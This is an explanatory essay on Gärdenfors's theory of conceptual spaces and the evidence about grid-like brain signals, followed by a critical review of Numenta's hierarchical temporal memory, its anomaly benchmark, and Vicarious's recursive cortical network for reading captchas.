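A conceptual space is a geometric space whose dimensions are qualities, such as sweetness or pitch, and whose regions are concepts. People can judge how far apart two examples are in such qualities. Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Lund University in Sweden, built a theory of meaning on these judgments in the book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000).

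Gärdenfors (2024), in *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*, seeks to explain how children learn words from so few examples. He calculates that a teenager who understands 50,000–60,000 words has learned nine or ten a day, often from a single example of each, whereas systems such as ChatGPT train on billions of examples. He proposes that children need so few because the geometry of the conceptual space supplies much of the information that the examples lack.

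### Regions, distances and prototypes

The theory starts from quality dimensions, such as temperature, height and pitch. Some dimensions always come together. Nobody can see the hue of a surface without also seeing how bright and how saturated it is, so these three dimensions form a domain, a group that belongs together and is separable from all other dimensions. An object is a point in the space, and the closer two points are, the more similar the objects. A common way to write this is

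$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-y_i)^2},\qquad s(x,y)=e^{-c\,d(x,y)}$$

where $d$ is the distance between two objects, $s$ is their similarity and $c$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The weight $w_i$ is the attention that dimension $i$ gets. For example, "roe" and "caviar" both refer to fish eggs, but "roe" puts more weight on biology and "caviar" on food.

A region is convex if it contains everything that lies between any two of its points. Gärdenfors proposes that a natural property, such as the meaning of a basic adjective, is a convex region of a single domain. If so, no language should have a single colour word for "green or orange", which would leave out the yellows in between, or an adjective for "long and hot", which would combine two domains. Gärdenfors cites strong support for the prediction about colour words. Most nouns need regions in several domains, such as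 colour, shape and taste for "apple".

Convex regions also fit the finding that people consider some members of a category more typical than others. For example, they consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. The most typical member, the prototype, can be the centre of the region. The learner averages the known examples of each concept to get its prototype, then assigns every other point in the space to the concept with the nearest prototype. With the distance formula above, the resulting cells, which form a Voronoi tessellation, are always convex.

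Suppose someone learns about limes and lemons from three examples of each. Colour runs from 0 (green) to 10 (yellow), and length is in centimetres. The limes are at (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 6), so their prototype is (2, 5). The lemons are at (8, 8), (9, 7) and (10, 9), so their prototype is (9, 8). A new fruit at (7, 5) is fairly yellow but short.

| Weight of colour | Weight of length | Distance to lime | Distance to lemon | Nearest prototype |
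|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | √(25 + 0) = 5.0 | √(4 + 9) = 3.6 | Lemon |
| 1 | 3 | √(25 + 0) = 5.0 | √(4 + 27) = 5.6 | Lime |

The fruit is classified as a lime once length counts more than about 2.3 times as much as colour. With $c = 0.5$, its similarity to the lemon prototype falls from 0.16 to 0.06, while its similarity to the lime prototype stays at 0.08. The new weighting tilts the boundary between the two concepts, though the fruit hasn't changed. Many limes turn yellow as they ripen, so a grocer would have good reason to give length more weight.

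### Who chooses the dimensions?

The example works because colour and length happen to separate limes from lemons. The theory explains much less about how a learner would find the right dimensions for an unfamiliar subject. Psychologists can sometimes recover them by asking people to judge the similarity of many pairs of things, then computing a low-dimensional space whose distances match those judgments. This has worked for many kinds of perception, but it requires many judgments.

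The claim about convexity also means little unless the dimensions are chosen independently of the concepts. One could invent a scale on which green is next to orange, and "green or orange" would then be a convex region. The prediction about colour words is a test of the claim because experiments on colour perception determine the space independently of the words, but nobody has a comparable space for concepts such as inflation or retirement.

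Whether a region is convex also depends on how distance is measured. For separate qualities such as colour and length, psychologists often use city-block distance, which adds up the differences in each quality. If the fruit example used this distance, the boundary between limes and lemons would have corners and neither region would be convex.

People's similarity judgments don't always behave like distances either. William James pointed out that a gas flame resembles the moon because both glow, and the moon resembles a football because both are round, but a flame and a football have little in common. In a fixed space, two things close to the moon can't be very far from each other. Amos Tversky and Itamar Gati found similar violations in experiments with simple two-dimensional figures, as Bokeria, Henson and Mok (2021) note in *Map-Like Representations of an Abstract Conceptual Space in the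 Human Brain*. A defender can plausibly reply that the weights change from one comparison to the next, but if they can change freely, the theory fits almost any set of judgments.

Abstract and relational concepts are the hardest to represent as regions in a space. Being an uncle, for example, depends on a person's relation to someone else, so a point that records only that person's own qualities can't represent it. Gärdenfors concentrates on basic words that children learn early and leaves more abstract ones for later work. For actions, he and Massimo Warglien add a model of events with an agent, a force, a patient (the thing acted on) and a result. When someone pushes a table, the force and the table's change of position are both vectors. But the model must also keep track of who did what to whom. Distances alone don't address this binding problem, though hypervectors do.

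### The hypothesis that grid cells map concepts

In 2018, Jacob Bellmund, Gärdenfors, Edvard Moser and Christian Doeller proposed that the brain maps conceptual spaces with the same place and grid cells that it uses for physical space. Grid cells would then measure the distance and direction between concepts.

Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue. Each block contains far too many neurons for a scanner to show the firing pattern of one cell. Doeller and others introduced an indirect method in 2010. Neighbouring grid cells have lattices with the same orientation, so their combined activity might depend on the direction of movement, with a peak every 60 degrees:

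$$\text{signal}(\varphi)=b+A\cos\big(6(\varphi-\varphi_0)\big)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the direction of movement, $\varphi_0$ is the orientation of the person's grid, $b$ is the average signal and $A$ is the strength of the effect. Researchers estimate $\varphi_0$ from half of the data, then check in the other half whether the signal is stronger for directions that line up with the grid. According to Discover, 42 volunteers moved through a virtual landscape in the 2010 study, and most had the six-fold pattern in the entorhinal cortex. Patterns with 4, 5, 7 or 8 peaks did not appear.

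Alexandra Constantinescu, Jill O'Reilly and Timothy Behrens applied the method to concepts in 2016. They used drawings of a bird whose neck and legs each varied in length, so changing the bird's shape meant moving through a two-dimensional space. Biomedical Odyssey's *How the brain makes sense with mental maps* (2016) reports that 28 people spent several hours learning which bird shapes went with which symbols. In the scanner, they watched a bird change shape for one second, imagined the change continuing for four more, and chose the symbol that went with the final shape.

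The signal peaked at six directions of change. It appeared in the entorhinal cortex, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes) and other areas that are also active during spatial navigation. The pattern was consistent between sessions on the same day and between sessions more than a week apart, so it is less likely to be an accident of one scan.

### Later experiments

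In *Spatially periodic computation in the entorhinal-hippocampal circuit during navigation*, Zhang and colleagues found the effect again with invented objects called Greebles. In the scanner, 33 people adjusted the lengths of two parts of a Greeble until it matched a target. The right entorhinal cortex had a six-fold signal, and the average effect was 0.62 times the variation between people. Patterns with 3, 4, 5 or 7 peaks were not significant there. However, they measured the effect in the part of the region that had already shown a significant six-fold signal, which tends to exaggerate its size and to favour six peaks over other numbers. They also found a three-fold pattern in the hippocampus, which they had predicted but nobody had reported before.

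The most recent experiment, reported in Ma and Kragel's *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* (2026), used emotions that varied in how pleasant and how intense they were. Eighteen people saw faces that changed expression and pairs of phrases that described changing situations. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the activity patterns for two movements through this emotion space had an average correlation of 0.080 when both movements lined up with the estimated grid and 0.073 when only one did. The difference was small but fairly consistent across people. A grid orientation estimated from the phrases also worked for the faces. But the entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are best known, had no six-fold signal. Ma and Kragel had expected one there and suggest that the scanner's weaker signal in that region may have hidden it.

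The location of the effect varies in other studies too. *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* reports it in the entorhinal cortex of people searching a space of imaginary molecules, while *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* reports it mainly in the right parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain. *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* calls its evidence for grid-like activity incomplete. If studies count a six-fold signal in any of several regions as a success, some will succeed by chance.

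Vowels are a more natural test than birds or Greebles, because people move through a space of vowels whenever they speak. Its two main dimensions correspond to how open the mouth is and how far forward the tongue is. Kaya, Soltanipour and Treves (2020), in *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, played 22 Italian speakers artificial sounds that moved through the middle of this space in 30 directions. They recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes and found no dominant six-fold pattern or any other symmetry. The brain signals seemed to reflect the sounds' phonetic features instead. This is only moderate evidence against a grid code, because scalp electrodes pick up little from deep structures such as the entorhinal cortex, and each sound lasted a quarter of a second.

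The largest of these experiments also did not detect a grid-like signal, although it tested virtual navigation rather than concepts. In *Failure to detect entorhinal grid-like signals in a passive navigation human fMRI study* (2026), Kransberg, Bråthen and colleagues registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance. They showed 110 people about 20 minutes of movement through a virtual room and asked them to remember where seven objects were. The six-fold signal in the entorhinal cortex was not significant, even among the 80 people under 40, and it was no stronger in people who remembered the objects better.

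One explanation for the failure is that the participants didn't control their own movement. Carrying a rodent around disrupts its grid cells. But people in the bird study didn't choose the movement they watched either, though they then had to imagine it continuing. The failure suggests that the measure is less dependable than it appears from a series of positive results in 18 to 42 people, but it doesn't refute the concept studies.

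### Does the scanner detect grid cells?

Even a reliable six-fold signal might not come from grid cells. The shifted lattices of the cells in a module cover the floor evenly, so the module's total activity is about the same everywhere, and a long straight path should produce the same total in any direction. Some other factor must therefore make the signal depend on direction.

Bin Khalid, Reifenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations*, simulated three possible explanations:

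- **Direction-sensitive cells.** Conjunctive cells, which have a grid pattern but also respond to the direction the animal faces, may prefer directions along the lattice.
- **Tiring.** A path along the lattice activates fewer different cells, but each one more often, and neurons that fire repeatedly may respond less.
- **Clustering.** Neighbouring cells may have lattices with similar positions, so a small block of tissue would not cover the floor evenly.

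All three could produce a six-fold signal under ideal conditions, but its strength varied by orders of magnitude and depended on the paths people took. Bin Khalid and colleagues thought conjunctive cells explained the signal best. But in *Can grid cells produce hexadirectional signals?*, Almog, Navarro Schroeder and Doan found that conjunctive cells recorded in rats did not produce it. They also argue that the standard analysis is insensitive to grid firing itself and can give false positives.

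The explanation from conjunctive cells would be harder to apply to concepts. A rat faces in some direction as it runs, but a person who imagines a bird's neck growing doesn't face in a corresponding direction, so the brain would need cells that respond to directions of change in the bird's shape. When a reviewer pointed out that the source of six-fold signals is still uncertain, Zhang and colleagues removed a phrase about "localizing grid cell activity" from their paper.

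The design of an experiment can also create a false grid-like signal. Simone Viganò and Manuela Piazza taught people four categories of objects that varied in size and pitch, with the categories arranged in a square. The directions between categories were 45 degrees apart, so the only ones that differed by a multiple of 60 degrees were opposites, such as A to B and B to A. Bokeria and colleagues point out that such a pair involves the same two categories. Brain activity could therefore be similar for both movements simply because the categories are the same.

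Recordings from single neurons avoid many of these problems. In 2017, Dmitriy Aronov and colleagues trained rats to change the pitch of a sound with a joystick. Some neurons in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex fired at particular pitches, and some of these were also place or grid cells when the rats ran around a room. So cells that represent location can also represent something else. But pitch has only one dimension, so the experiment could not test whether the cells' firing fields would form a hexagonal lattice in a two-dimensional space.

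### Grids from learning clusters

Mok and Love (2019), in *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells based on clustering models*, suggest that the brain has a general method for learning concepts and that this method produces a grid in an open room, the reverse of the relationship Bellmund's group proposes. Their model starts with a fixed number of cluster centres at random positions. Each new experience pulls the nearest centre a little closer, by the same running-average rule that illustrated slow learning in the neocortex. This is nearly the same as averaging examples into prototypes in Gärdenfors's theory.

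The positions of the centres depend on where the experiences are. Experiences of real concepts are unevenly distributed. For example, animals that fly tend to be small and have wings, and no animal the size of an elephant flies, so the centres gather where the animals are. A rat in an empty box visits every part of the floor about equally, so the centres spread out, and the most even arrangement is roughly hexagonal, like tennis balls packed into a box. In this account, the centres correspond to place cells, and grid cells monitor how well the current experience matches the nearest centre.

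In the simulations, 45.3% of the solutions in a square box and 38.6% in a circular one were regular enough to count as grids. Mok and Love compare these figures with 45% and 38% of cells in rodent experiments. The pattern also became less regular when they changed the square to a trapezoid, as it does in rats. The model is less convincing as an explanation of path integration, because its grid cells only check for a match and do not update the animal's position.

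Mok and Love's model can also explain the bird study. The experimenters used every combination of neck and leg length, so the model predicts a grid, as does the theory that grid cells are a universal coordinate system. The theories differ when examples form clumps, as they do for realistic concepts. The six-fold signal should remain if the coordinate theory is right, whereas Mok and Love predict that it will disappear. Most experiments so far have covered their spaces evenly, so they can't distinguish the two theories.

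On the first test, the evidence is good for part of the theory. People judge many things by similarity and find some examples more typical than others, and convex regions describe colour words well. Some evidence also suggests that the brain adjusts its maps to the task. *Mapping knowledge*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, describes an experiment in which objects varied in three features but only two determined their category. The mapping in the hippocampus distinguished the two relevant features from the third, as expected if relevant dimensions get more weight. The evidence that grid cells provide the coordinates is much weaker.

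### Extracting dimensions from a language model

Engineers have found conceptual spaces hard to build because collecting similarity judgments from people is slow. Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, use a language model instead. They define each dimension by describing a prototype, such as "a very sweet food" for sweetness. The model computes an embedding for each piece of text, which is a vector that is usually similar for texts with similar meanings. To estimate how sweet a banana is, they multiply the embedding of "food item banana" by that of "a very sweet food", component by component, and add up the products. A higher total should mean a sweeter food.

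Kumar and colleagues tested the method on 590 foods that people had rated for six qualities, such as sweetness and bitterness. Given two foods, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights at first put them in the right order only 53.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The embeddings of general descriptions were in a different part of the space from those of particular foods. They then trained the model on 123 other properties, such as "long river", with seven examples of each. This brought the descriptions closer to their examples and raised the accuracy to 72.4%. Adding human ratings of rocks, smells and music raised it only to about 72.7%.

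Predicted sweetness had a correlation of 0.75 with people's ratings. The model's mistakes included rating coffee with sugar as far too sweet and cola as not sweet enough. The same model reached 68.6% when Kumar and colleagues trained it to compare foods two at a time. GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025, did slightly worse than 72.7% on taste with no special training, but it was much better on physical size, with 98.2% compared with 75.3%. The new method's main advantage is convenience, because it needs one embedding per food and one for the description, while comparing every pair of 590 foods would take 173,755 questions for each quality.

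This passes the second test for dimensions, but not for the whole theory. Kumar and colleagues tested how well the method ranked things, but not whether distances in the resulting space match people's similarity judgments or whether concepts form convex regions in it.

### Chess strategies as regions

In *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces*, Banaee and Lowry (2025) tried the theory on abstract concepts, where it is weakest. They described chess positions by seven qualities: material, mobility, vulnerability, control of the centre, flow (how well the pieces coordinate), pressure and space. They marked out regions for three strategies: attacking the king, sacrificing material for a better position, and dominating space. A game is a path through this space. Their program recognizes a strategy when the path stays in that strategy's region for several moves and heads towards its centre.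 Each player has a separate path, because the same position can be an attack for one and a threat for the other.

Banaee and Lowry illustrated the method with two famous games. In Mikhail Tal's game against Hans-Joachim Hecht in 1962, White's path entered the region for a king attack after move 15 and stayed there for three moves, which agreed with expert commentary. In Tigran Petrosian's game against Luděk Pachman in 1961, the program detected a sacrifice soon after move 13. But two hand-picked games can't show how often the program would miss a strategy or report one that isn't there.

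Banaee and Lowry chose the dimensions and drew the boundaries by hand, and they describe both tasks as open problems. The difficulty is visible in their paper, where one passage describes a king attack as having low vulnerability and another describes it as having high vulnerability. Both descriptions make sense, since an attacker wants a safe king but often accepts risks. The strategy may therefore not be a single convex region in these dimensions.

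A neural network can learn such qualities without anyone choosing them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, and researchers later found that its internal activity contained information about many human chess concepts, such as king safety and material. Banaee and Lowry based their own list on that research.

### What learned embeddings already do

Deep networks already use much of Gärdenfors's geometry. The last layer of an ordinary classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each category and chooses the category with the highest sum. The boundary between any two categories is therefore flat, so every category is automatically a convex region of the last layer's input space. Finding convex categories there is thus only weak evidence for the theory. The earlier layers do the more difficult part, transforming images or words so that flat boundaries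 can separate them.

Networks can also learn from a few examples in the way Gärdenfors describes. In 2017, Jake Snell, Kevin Swersky and Richard Zemel introduced prototypical networks, which average the embeddings of a few examples of each class and assign each new item to the class with the nearest average. After seeing one example of each of five unfamiliar handwritten characters, the network identified new examples of them 98.8% of the time. With small photographs, it got 49.4% right after one example of each class and 68.2% after five. The rule for dividing the space is the same as in the fruit example, but the network learned the space by backpropagation on many other classes. Much of what looks like learning from one example therefore happened during that earlier training, and the same may be true of children.

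Even without the theory, then, learned embeddings do most of what conceptual spaces are meant to do, for abstract words as well as for colours and tastes. They also pass the fourth test, since every large language model depends on them. Explicit conceptual spaces have not passed the third test, because the chess study includes no comparison with a conventional network and the space of tastes was itself derived from one.

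Conceptual spaces still offer dimensions that people can name. An embedding has hundreds or thousands of components, and a single component rarely means anything on its own. If a system placed foods by sweetness and saltiness instead, a person could see why it had confused two foods. Kumar and colleagues want conceptual spaces mainly for this kind of explanation. The features that sparse autoencoders find in language models are an alternative source of explanations. Researchers don't have to list these features in advance, but someone still has to work out what each one means.

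## Hierarchical temporal memory: learning sequences with sparse cells

Hierarchical temporal memory (HTM) is a theory of how the neocortex learns sequences, and also the name of several programs based on that theory. It applies sparse distributed representations (SDRs) to data that arrive over time, such as a melody or sensor readings. Numenta, the company that developed HTM, spent more than a decade trying to turn it into useful software.

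### From a book to a company

Jeff Hawkins, the engineer who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, set out the original idea in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee. Hawkins argued that the neocortex is mainly a memory that stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what comes next. Since the wiring of the cortex looks similar everywhere, he thought every area does this in essentially the same way.

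In 2005, Hawkins founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky, who had run Palm, and Dileep George, a doctoral student in electrical engineering at Stanford. George developed the first HTM program, a tree of identical nodes. Each node learned which patterns were common in its part of the input, grouped those that tended to follow one another, and passed its best guess about the current group to the node above. Around 2010, Numenta replaced this program with a very different one built from model neurons. George left that year to co-found a rival company, Vicarious. The published tests of HTM as a predictor and anomaly detector mostly concern the second version.

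### A neuron that predicts

*Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* (Hawkins and Ahmad, 2015) starts from the fact that a typical cortical neuron receives signals through thousands of contacts called synapses. Most are so far from the cell body that a single one has almost no effect. But when 8 to 20 neighbouring synapses on a dendrite are active together, they set off a local spike that brings the cell closer to firing without making it fire.

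Hawkins and Ahmad propose that this half-ready state is a prediction. Each segment of a dendrite learns to recognize a pattern of activity that often comes just before the cell fires. A cell with 6,000 synapses could recognize roughly 300 patterns if it used about 20 synapses for each.

The model arranges its cells in minicolumns, small groups in which every cell responds to the same input. A typical network has 2,048 minicolumns of 32 cells each. It handles each new input in four steps:

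1. It turns the input into an SDR by activating the 40 minicolumns that match the input best.
2. In each active minicolumn, any cells that had predicted the input fire and silence the others. If none had predicted it, all 32 cells fire.
3. Every cell compares its dendrite segments with the cells that are now active. If enough connections on one segment come from active cells, the cell predicts that it will fire next.
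4. The network strengthens the connections that led to correct predictions and weakens those that did not.

For the cells of an active minicolumn $j$, the second step amounts to

$$a_{ij}(t)=\max\Big(p_{ij}(t-1),\;1-\max_k\, p_{kj}(t-1)\Big)$$

where $a_{ij}(t)$ is 1 if cell $i$ fires at time $t$, and $p_{ij}(t-1)$ is 1 if that cell had predicted the input. The inner maximum is 1 if any cell in the minicolumn had predicted it. Cells in inactive minicolumns stay silent.

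Each potential connection has a permanence, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how far a synapse has grown, and learning changes this number. A connection works only if its permanence is above a threshold, and all working connections have equal strength. When a cell predicts correctly, permanence rises for the responsible segment's connections from cells that were active just before and falls for its other connections. If no cell in a minicolumn predicted the input, the cell whose segment came closest to a match learns instead. If a cell predicts an input that does not come, the permanence of the connections that led to the prediction falls slightly.

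In *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model*, Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins (2015) set the permanence threshold at 0.5, started new connections at 0.21 and added 0.1 with each repetition. Under this local learning rule, a new connection starts to work after three further repetitions, when its permanence reaches 0.51, so one chance event doesn't change the network's predictions.

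### The same letter in two contexts

Suppose the network has to learn the sequences ABCD and XBCY. After C, it should predict D if the sequence began with A, and Y if it began with X. Both sequences share B and C, so the network has to retain which letter came first while it processes them.

At first, the network can't predict any letter, so all the cells in a letter's minicolumns fire when it appears. B therefore produces the same activity after A as after X. But when B follows A, one cell in each of B's minicolumns learns to recognize the activity for A. When B follows X, different cells learn to recognize the activity for X. With these two sets of cells labeled B′ and B″, one set of C's cells (C′) can likewise learn to follow B′, and another (C″) can learn to follow B″.

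| Input | Cells that fire for the last letter | Next prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | B′ | C′ |
| A, B, C | C′ | D |
| X, B | B″ | C″ |
| X, B, C | C″ | Y |
| B alone | All cells in B's minicolumns | C′ and C″ |
| B, C without a first letter | C′ and C″ | D and Y |

The active minicolumns represent the letter, and the choice of active cell within each one represents the context. With one of 32 cells active in each of 40 minicolumns, the same letter could have 32⁴⁰ different codes, or about 10⁶⁰. The network is limited much more tightly by the number of transitions its dendrites can store, which Hawkins and Ahmad estimate at about 320,000 for a network of this size if each cell recognizes 200 patterns.

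They tested the network on a stream that mixed repeated six-letter sequences with random letters, so that no method could predict more than half of it. HTM reached this 50% limit. A version with one cell per minicolumn, which can't represent context, reached about 33%. This ablation shows that the extra cells improve prediction by representing context, as intended.

Whether the cortex works this way is less certain. Dendrites produce local spikes, and recordings show that activity becomes sparser when the input is predictable. But the theory also requires the cells in a minicolumn to fire together when an input is unexpected, which Hawkins and Ahmad presented as an untested prediction. They had no specific proposal for how these cells could excite each other while learning the same input and inhibit each other once one of them has predicted it. On the first test, HTM's components are therefore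 realistic, but the circuit that connects them is still speculative.

### Predicting taxi demand

Cui and colleagues, all at Numenta, compared HTM with several other methods. The strongest was long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network, trained by backpropagation, that learns what to keep in memory and what to discard. The first comparison used artificial sequences separated by random symbols. HTM and an LSTM regularly retrained on a long stretch of recent data both learned to predict the endings perfectly, but HTM needed to see each symbol only once.

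When Cui and colleagues swapped the endings, HTM recovered much faster than an LSTM retrained on stored data that still included the old endings. An LSTM that learned continuously also recovered quickly, although it had never predicted perfectly. Networks do well on this test by replacing old knowledge, so it provides little evidence about catastrophic forgetting.

When a sequence had four possible endings, HTM also predicted all of them, which LSTM failed to do. However, Cui and colleagues had trained LSTM to output a dense vector for the next symbol, and the average of several such vectors may not resemble any of them. They rejected using one output per symbol as impractical when there are many symbols. Language models now do this, giving a probability for each of 100,000 or more tokens.

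HTM's accuracy fell to about 50% when a random symbol replaced one element in each sequence, because the model lost the context. On a small artificial grammar, its accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 100% for LSTM.

For a realistic test, Cui and colleagues used half-hourly counts of taxi passengers in New York. The programs predicted the count two and a half hours ahead from past counts, the time of day and the day of the week. HTM kept the settings from the artificial task, while the team tuned LSTM by hand. The two were about equally accurate and clearly better than the other methods. The team then altered the data from 1 April onwards, reducing passenger numbers by 20% on weekday mornings and increasing them by 20% on weekday nights. HTM's error returned to normal in about two weeks, while LSTM's stayed high for much longer.

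These results pass the second test and seem to make a good start on the third. But Struye and Latré, at the University of Antwerp, found in *Hierarchical Temporal Memory and Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Prediction* (2020) that the LSTM had been badly set up. After each weekly retraining, the program erased the network's memory of recent inputs and immediately used the network to make a prediction. They corrected this, used a newer training method and searched thousands of settings. They also removed small leaks of future information from both systems. Tuning HTM did not improve it.

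Their table gives errors relative to those of a simple forecast that repeats the number from 24 hours earlier. A score of 1 means the error is the same as that forecast's, and lower scores are better.

| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| HTM as originally designed | 0.515 |
| HTM without its sequence memory | 0.478 |
| Simple feedforward network modelled on HTM | 0.444 |
| LSTM that reads the data one step at a time | 0.377 |
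| LSTM that receives the last 75 steps all at once | 0.324 |
| Simple feedforward network modelled on that LSTM | 0.324 |

The second row is the most damaging for HTM. With its sequence memory switched off, the program was slightly more accurate and took about a quarter of the time. Training the sequence memory in advance also brought the error down to 0.478, but no lower. The theory's central mechanism therefore added nothing on this task. Memory wasn't necessary for the best LSTM's result either, since a feedforward network given the same recent data did just as well.

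HTM seems to have relied on the time and day instead. When Struye and Latré withheld them, its error rose to 1.93, almost twice that of the simple forecast. LSTM's error rose only to 0.364, so it could find the daily pattern from the passenger numbers alone.

The comparison slightly favours LSTM, because Struye and Latré chose its settings using part of the data on which they then scored it. But on later data not used for this choice, LSTM's error was still about 27% lower than the best HTM's. They also tested a series with a long-term trend, the number of comments posted on Reddit each hour. An unmodified LSTM did badly (error 0.948) and HTM adapted well (0.541), but LSTM did better still (0.311) with the data rescaled in each short window. They did not repeat the experiment with a sudden change in the daily pattern, so HTM may still have an advantage there, but it fails the third test for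 ordinary prediction.

### An anomaly benchmark and its critics

Numenta's main practical use for HTM was anomaly detection, which means finding unusual behaviour in a stream of data, such as a server that is about to fail. Ahmad and Purdy (2016), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics*, describe how the program does this. It first measures how much of the current input the network failed to predict:

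$$s_t=1-\frac{\pi_{t-1}\cdot a_t}{|a_t|}$$

Here $a_t$ is the SDR of the input and $\pi_{t-1}$ is the union of the SDRs that the network predicted. If the network predicted 30 of the 40 active bits, the score is 0.25. If it predicted two different inputs, the score is 0 when either one arrives.

Some streams are always hard to predict, so a high score doesn't always justify an alarm. The program therefore compares the average of the last 10 scores with the distribution of the last 8,000. Suppose the scores usually average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If one of the last 10 scores is 1 and the other nine are typical, the recent average rises to 0.28, which is unremarkable. If six of them are 1, it rises to 0.68, which is 4.8 standard deviations above normal, and the program reports an anomaly.

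Numenta built a benchmark to compare anomaly detectors. Lavin and Ahmad (2015) describe it in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*. Its 58 data series include server loads, machine temperatures and mentions on social media. People labelled the anomalies using written rules. A detector gets more credit for early detections than for late ones and loses points for false alarms. A perfect detector scores 100, and one that never raises an alarm scores 0.

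| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| Numenta's HTM | 64.7 |
| Twitter's detector | 47.1 |
| Etsy's detector | 35.7 |
| Random scores | 16.8 |

In one series of readings from a sensor inside an industrial machine, only HTM detected a subtle change before a catastrophic failure. But Numenta had chosen the data, written the scoring rules and entered its own program, though it published the data and code so others could check them. The benchmark also tuned each detector's alarm threshold on the same data used for the final score, which is partly why random scores received 16.8 points.

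HTM's lead is also hard to attribute to its sequence memory. Ahmad and Purdy note that comparing anomaly scores with recent ones would work with any method that produces such scores. A fair test of the sequence memory would add this step to the other detectors too, which Lavin and Ahmad didn't do in their comparison.

A more basic objection is that many of the problems may be too easy. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined popular benchmarks from Numenta, Yahoo, NASA and others. They found that a single line of simple code could solve most of the examples in Numenta's collection. In Yahoo's, they counted 316 of 367 series that such a line could solve. They often chose the numbers in these lines separately for each series while looking at the answers, so the lines are not working detectors. But the results show that many anomalies are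 so obvious that finding them is weak evidence of a method's quality.

Wu and Keogh also questioned the labels in Numenta's benchmark. Its New York taxi data has five official anomalies: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, such as Independence Day, Labor Day and the protests after a grand jury decided not to indict officers over the death of Eric Garner. The benchmark would count detections of these events as false positives. The "marathon" anomaly was really caused by the clocks changing that day.

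Wu and Keogh recommended abandoning all four of the main benchmarks they examined. Researchers were still dealing with the problem when *PaAno* (2026) used a newer collection with corrected labels. A high score on Numenta's benchmark is therefore weak evidence that HTM beats a well-tuned alternative, though this doesn't show that HTM is a poor detector. Wu and Keogh were just as critical of deep learning, and knew of no convincing evidence that it beat much simpler methods at anomaly detection.

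### Numenta turns to conventional networks

HTM never got far beyond such streams, so it did not reach the scale that the fourth test requires. Cui and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested it only on simple categories and single numbers, and that it might not cope with speech or video. They suggested combining it with deep networks, which could extract the features first. They also used only one layer of cells, so they didn't test the hierarchy in HTM's name.

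From about 2019, Numenta put more of its effort into making conventional networks sparse, which brought the gains in noise resistance and speed discussed under sparse codes, and its products later moved in the same direction. In the 2010s, the company had offered Grok, anomaly detection software based on HTM. But when it hired a head of business development in August 2023, Numenta called itself a "longtime research company" that was bringing its first commercial products to market.

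Numenta named its main product NuPIC, short for Numenta Platform for Intelligent Computing, which had been the name of its HTM software since 2007. The new NuPIC instead ran conventional language models on ordinary Intel processors. In a press release for version 2.0, Numenta (2024) claimed that its performance could "significantly surpass" that of graphics processors. In January 2025, Numenta announced that its project on a later theory, in which cortical columns learn objects, had become an independent nonprofit.

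Numenta had better access to HTM than anyone else and a strong incentive to make it succeed, but it ended up selling a way to run deep networks faster. That product keeps the sparseness from Numenta's theory of the cortex but not the predictive cells or local learning. Companies can change direction for many reasons, though, and customers in 2023 wanted language models.

### Vicarious and the recursive cortical network

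Numenta kept the sequence learning from the original idea and added detailed neurons. At Vicarious, George built the recursive cortical network (RCN) from the other half of the idea, the hierarchy and the exchange of guesses between its levels. He and his colleagues described RCN in *Science* in 2017 and tested it on text captchas, the distorted letters that websites used to tell people from programs.

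RCN represents a letter mainly by its outline, separately from the colour or texture inside. Small pieces of edge combine into corners and curves, and these combine into letters. Each piece can shift a little, so the network can recognize a distorted letter. Sideways connections make neighbouring pieces shift together so that the outline stays unbroken, an idea based on connections between cells in the visual cortex. To read an image, the network works in two directions:

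1. Going up the hierarchy, it finds letters that might be present.
2. Going back down, it checks each candidate against the image and works out which edges belong to it and which are hidden behind another letter.
3. It chooses the combination of letters that explains the image best.

RCN learned from a few clean examples of each letter, without backpropagation. It solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs, 64.4% of BotDetect's captchas, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. Security researchers consider a captcha broken if a program can solve it more than 1% of the time.

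Deep networks could already read captchas, so accuracy was not RCN's main achievement. George and colleagues trained a deep network on about 2.3 million images, and it solved nearly 90% of the reCAPTCHA images. But its accuracy fell to 38% when they increased the spacing between the letters by 15%, and to 7% at 25%. People would hardly notice the change, and it didn't reduce RCN's accuracy.

This is good evidence that built-in knowledge about shapes can replace a great deal of data. However, the designers picked a font that resembled the one in the captchas, and they tuned the program's settings on real examples. An engineer could probably also have fixed the deep network's weakness by training it on millions of computer-generated captchas with varied spacing. Most importantly, letters are unusually well suited to a model based on outlines. George and colleagues did not show that RCN could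 compete with deep networks at recognizing thousands of kinds of objects in ordinary photographs, where outlines are often unclear.

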